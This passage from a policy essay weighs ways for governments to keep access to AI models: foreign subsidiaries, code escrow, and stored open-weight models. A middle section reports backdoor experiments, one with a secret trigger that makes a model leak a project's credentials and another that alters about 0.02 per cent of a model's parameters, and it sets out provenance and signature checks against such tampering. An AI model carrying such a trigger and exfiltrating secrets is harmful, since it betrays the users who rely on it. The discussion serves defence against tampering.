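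A frontier developer could copy Amazon's arrangement by having a European subsidiary run its models from a European data centre. The staff would already have the weights, the software and the chips, so they could continue the service immediately if the connection to America failed. However, the subsidiary would probably have to stop if the parent's government ordered it to. Using a European cloud company would not remove this problem. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June 2026 businesses using Anthropic's models through major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as its direct customers, because the duty to comply fell on the developer.

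An independent escrow firm could strengthen both arrangements by holding Microsoft's Swiss copy of the source code and testing whether Delos or Bleu could build a working service from it without help from Microsoft's American staff. Escrow firms already handle source code, so this would be a much smaller change for them than guarding frontier weights. The test would still be expensive, because a cloud service contains far more software than a bank's payment program.

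### A government that stores an open model

A government can avoid most questions about release by downloading the weights of an open model and keeping them itself. It then needs no release condition, and nobody can order an agent to withhold its copy. Woodward and Rogoyski call this a hedge that no producer government can switch off.

A government that uses an open model gives up some capability. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in the test of V8 flaws, well behind the strongest closed models but ahead of the previous best open model's 24 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much defensive work, such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need a frontier model. They estimate that adapting an open model to a country's languages and needs would cost less than $10 million. A government might therefore use an open model for most of its work and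 seek escrow only for the few tasks that need a more capable one.

Future open models may not be as good, because developers or their governments may decide to stop publishing the weights. But a government can keep a copy of every strong model that has already been released. Storing them all would cost very little compared with the price of the chips.

Secrecy is no longer a concern, since anyone can obtain the same files. Tampering is a greater danger, particularly when the files don't come from the original developer. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to add hidden behaviour to a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When someone used the altered model for programming and it encountered a secret trigger, it leaked the project's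 passwords and other credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a hidden behaviour by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters.

Testing a model's answers is unlikely to find changes like these. In joint guidance described in the same article, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to establish where a model came from before they study how it behaves. The developer can sign its files cryptographically so that anyone can confirm a copy matches the original. If there is no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its absence as an unresolved risk.

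A signature can't reveal what the developer put into the model. Researchers at F5 Labs point out that developers of open models seldom disclose their training data and that outsiders can't confirm the training was honest. A European ministry that stored a Chinese model because it feared an American cut-off would still have to decide how far to trust the Chinese developer. It could keep models from several countries and compare their answers on important questions, but this would not expose a backdoor if nobody happened to use its trigger.

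Help Net Security notes that open models often arrive as bare files without safeguards, so the government also has to provide its own. Officials would need to control who used the model and keep records of what users asked it to do. If officials trained it on secret documents, they would need to protect the adapted weights from spies, even though the original weights were public.

A commercial escrow firm could be quite good at preserving open models. It could download each model on the day of its release, check the signature, and save it with the working software and instructions. It could then run the model from time to time to confirm that newer chips and programs had not made it unusable. Several governments could share the cost because they would all need the same files. The firm would have to prevent anyone from altering the archive, and each government could check this by keeping its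 own list of checksums. The firm would not need to stop foreign intelligence services from copying the files. No government could gain much by forbidding the firm to release them, as long as the firm's customers already had their own copies.
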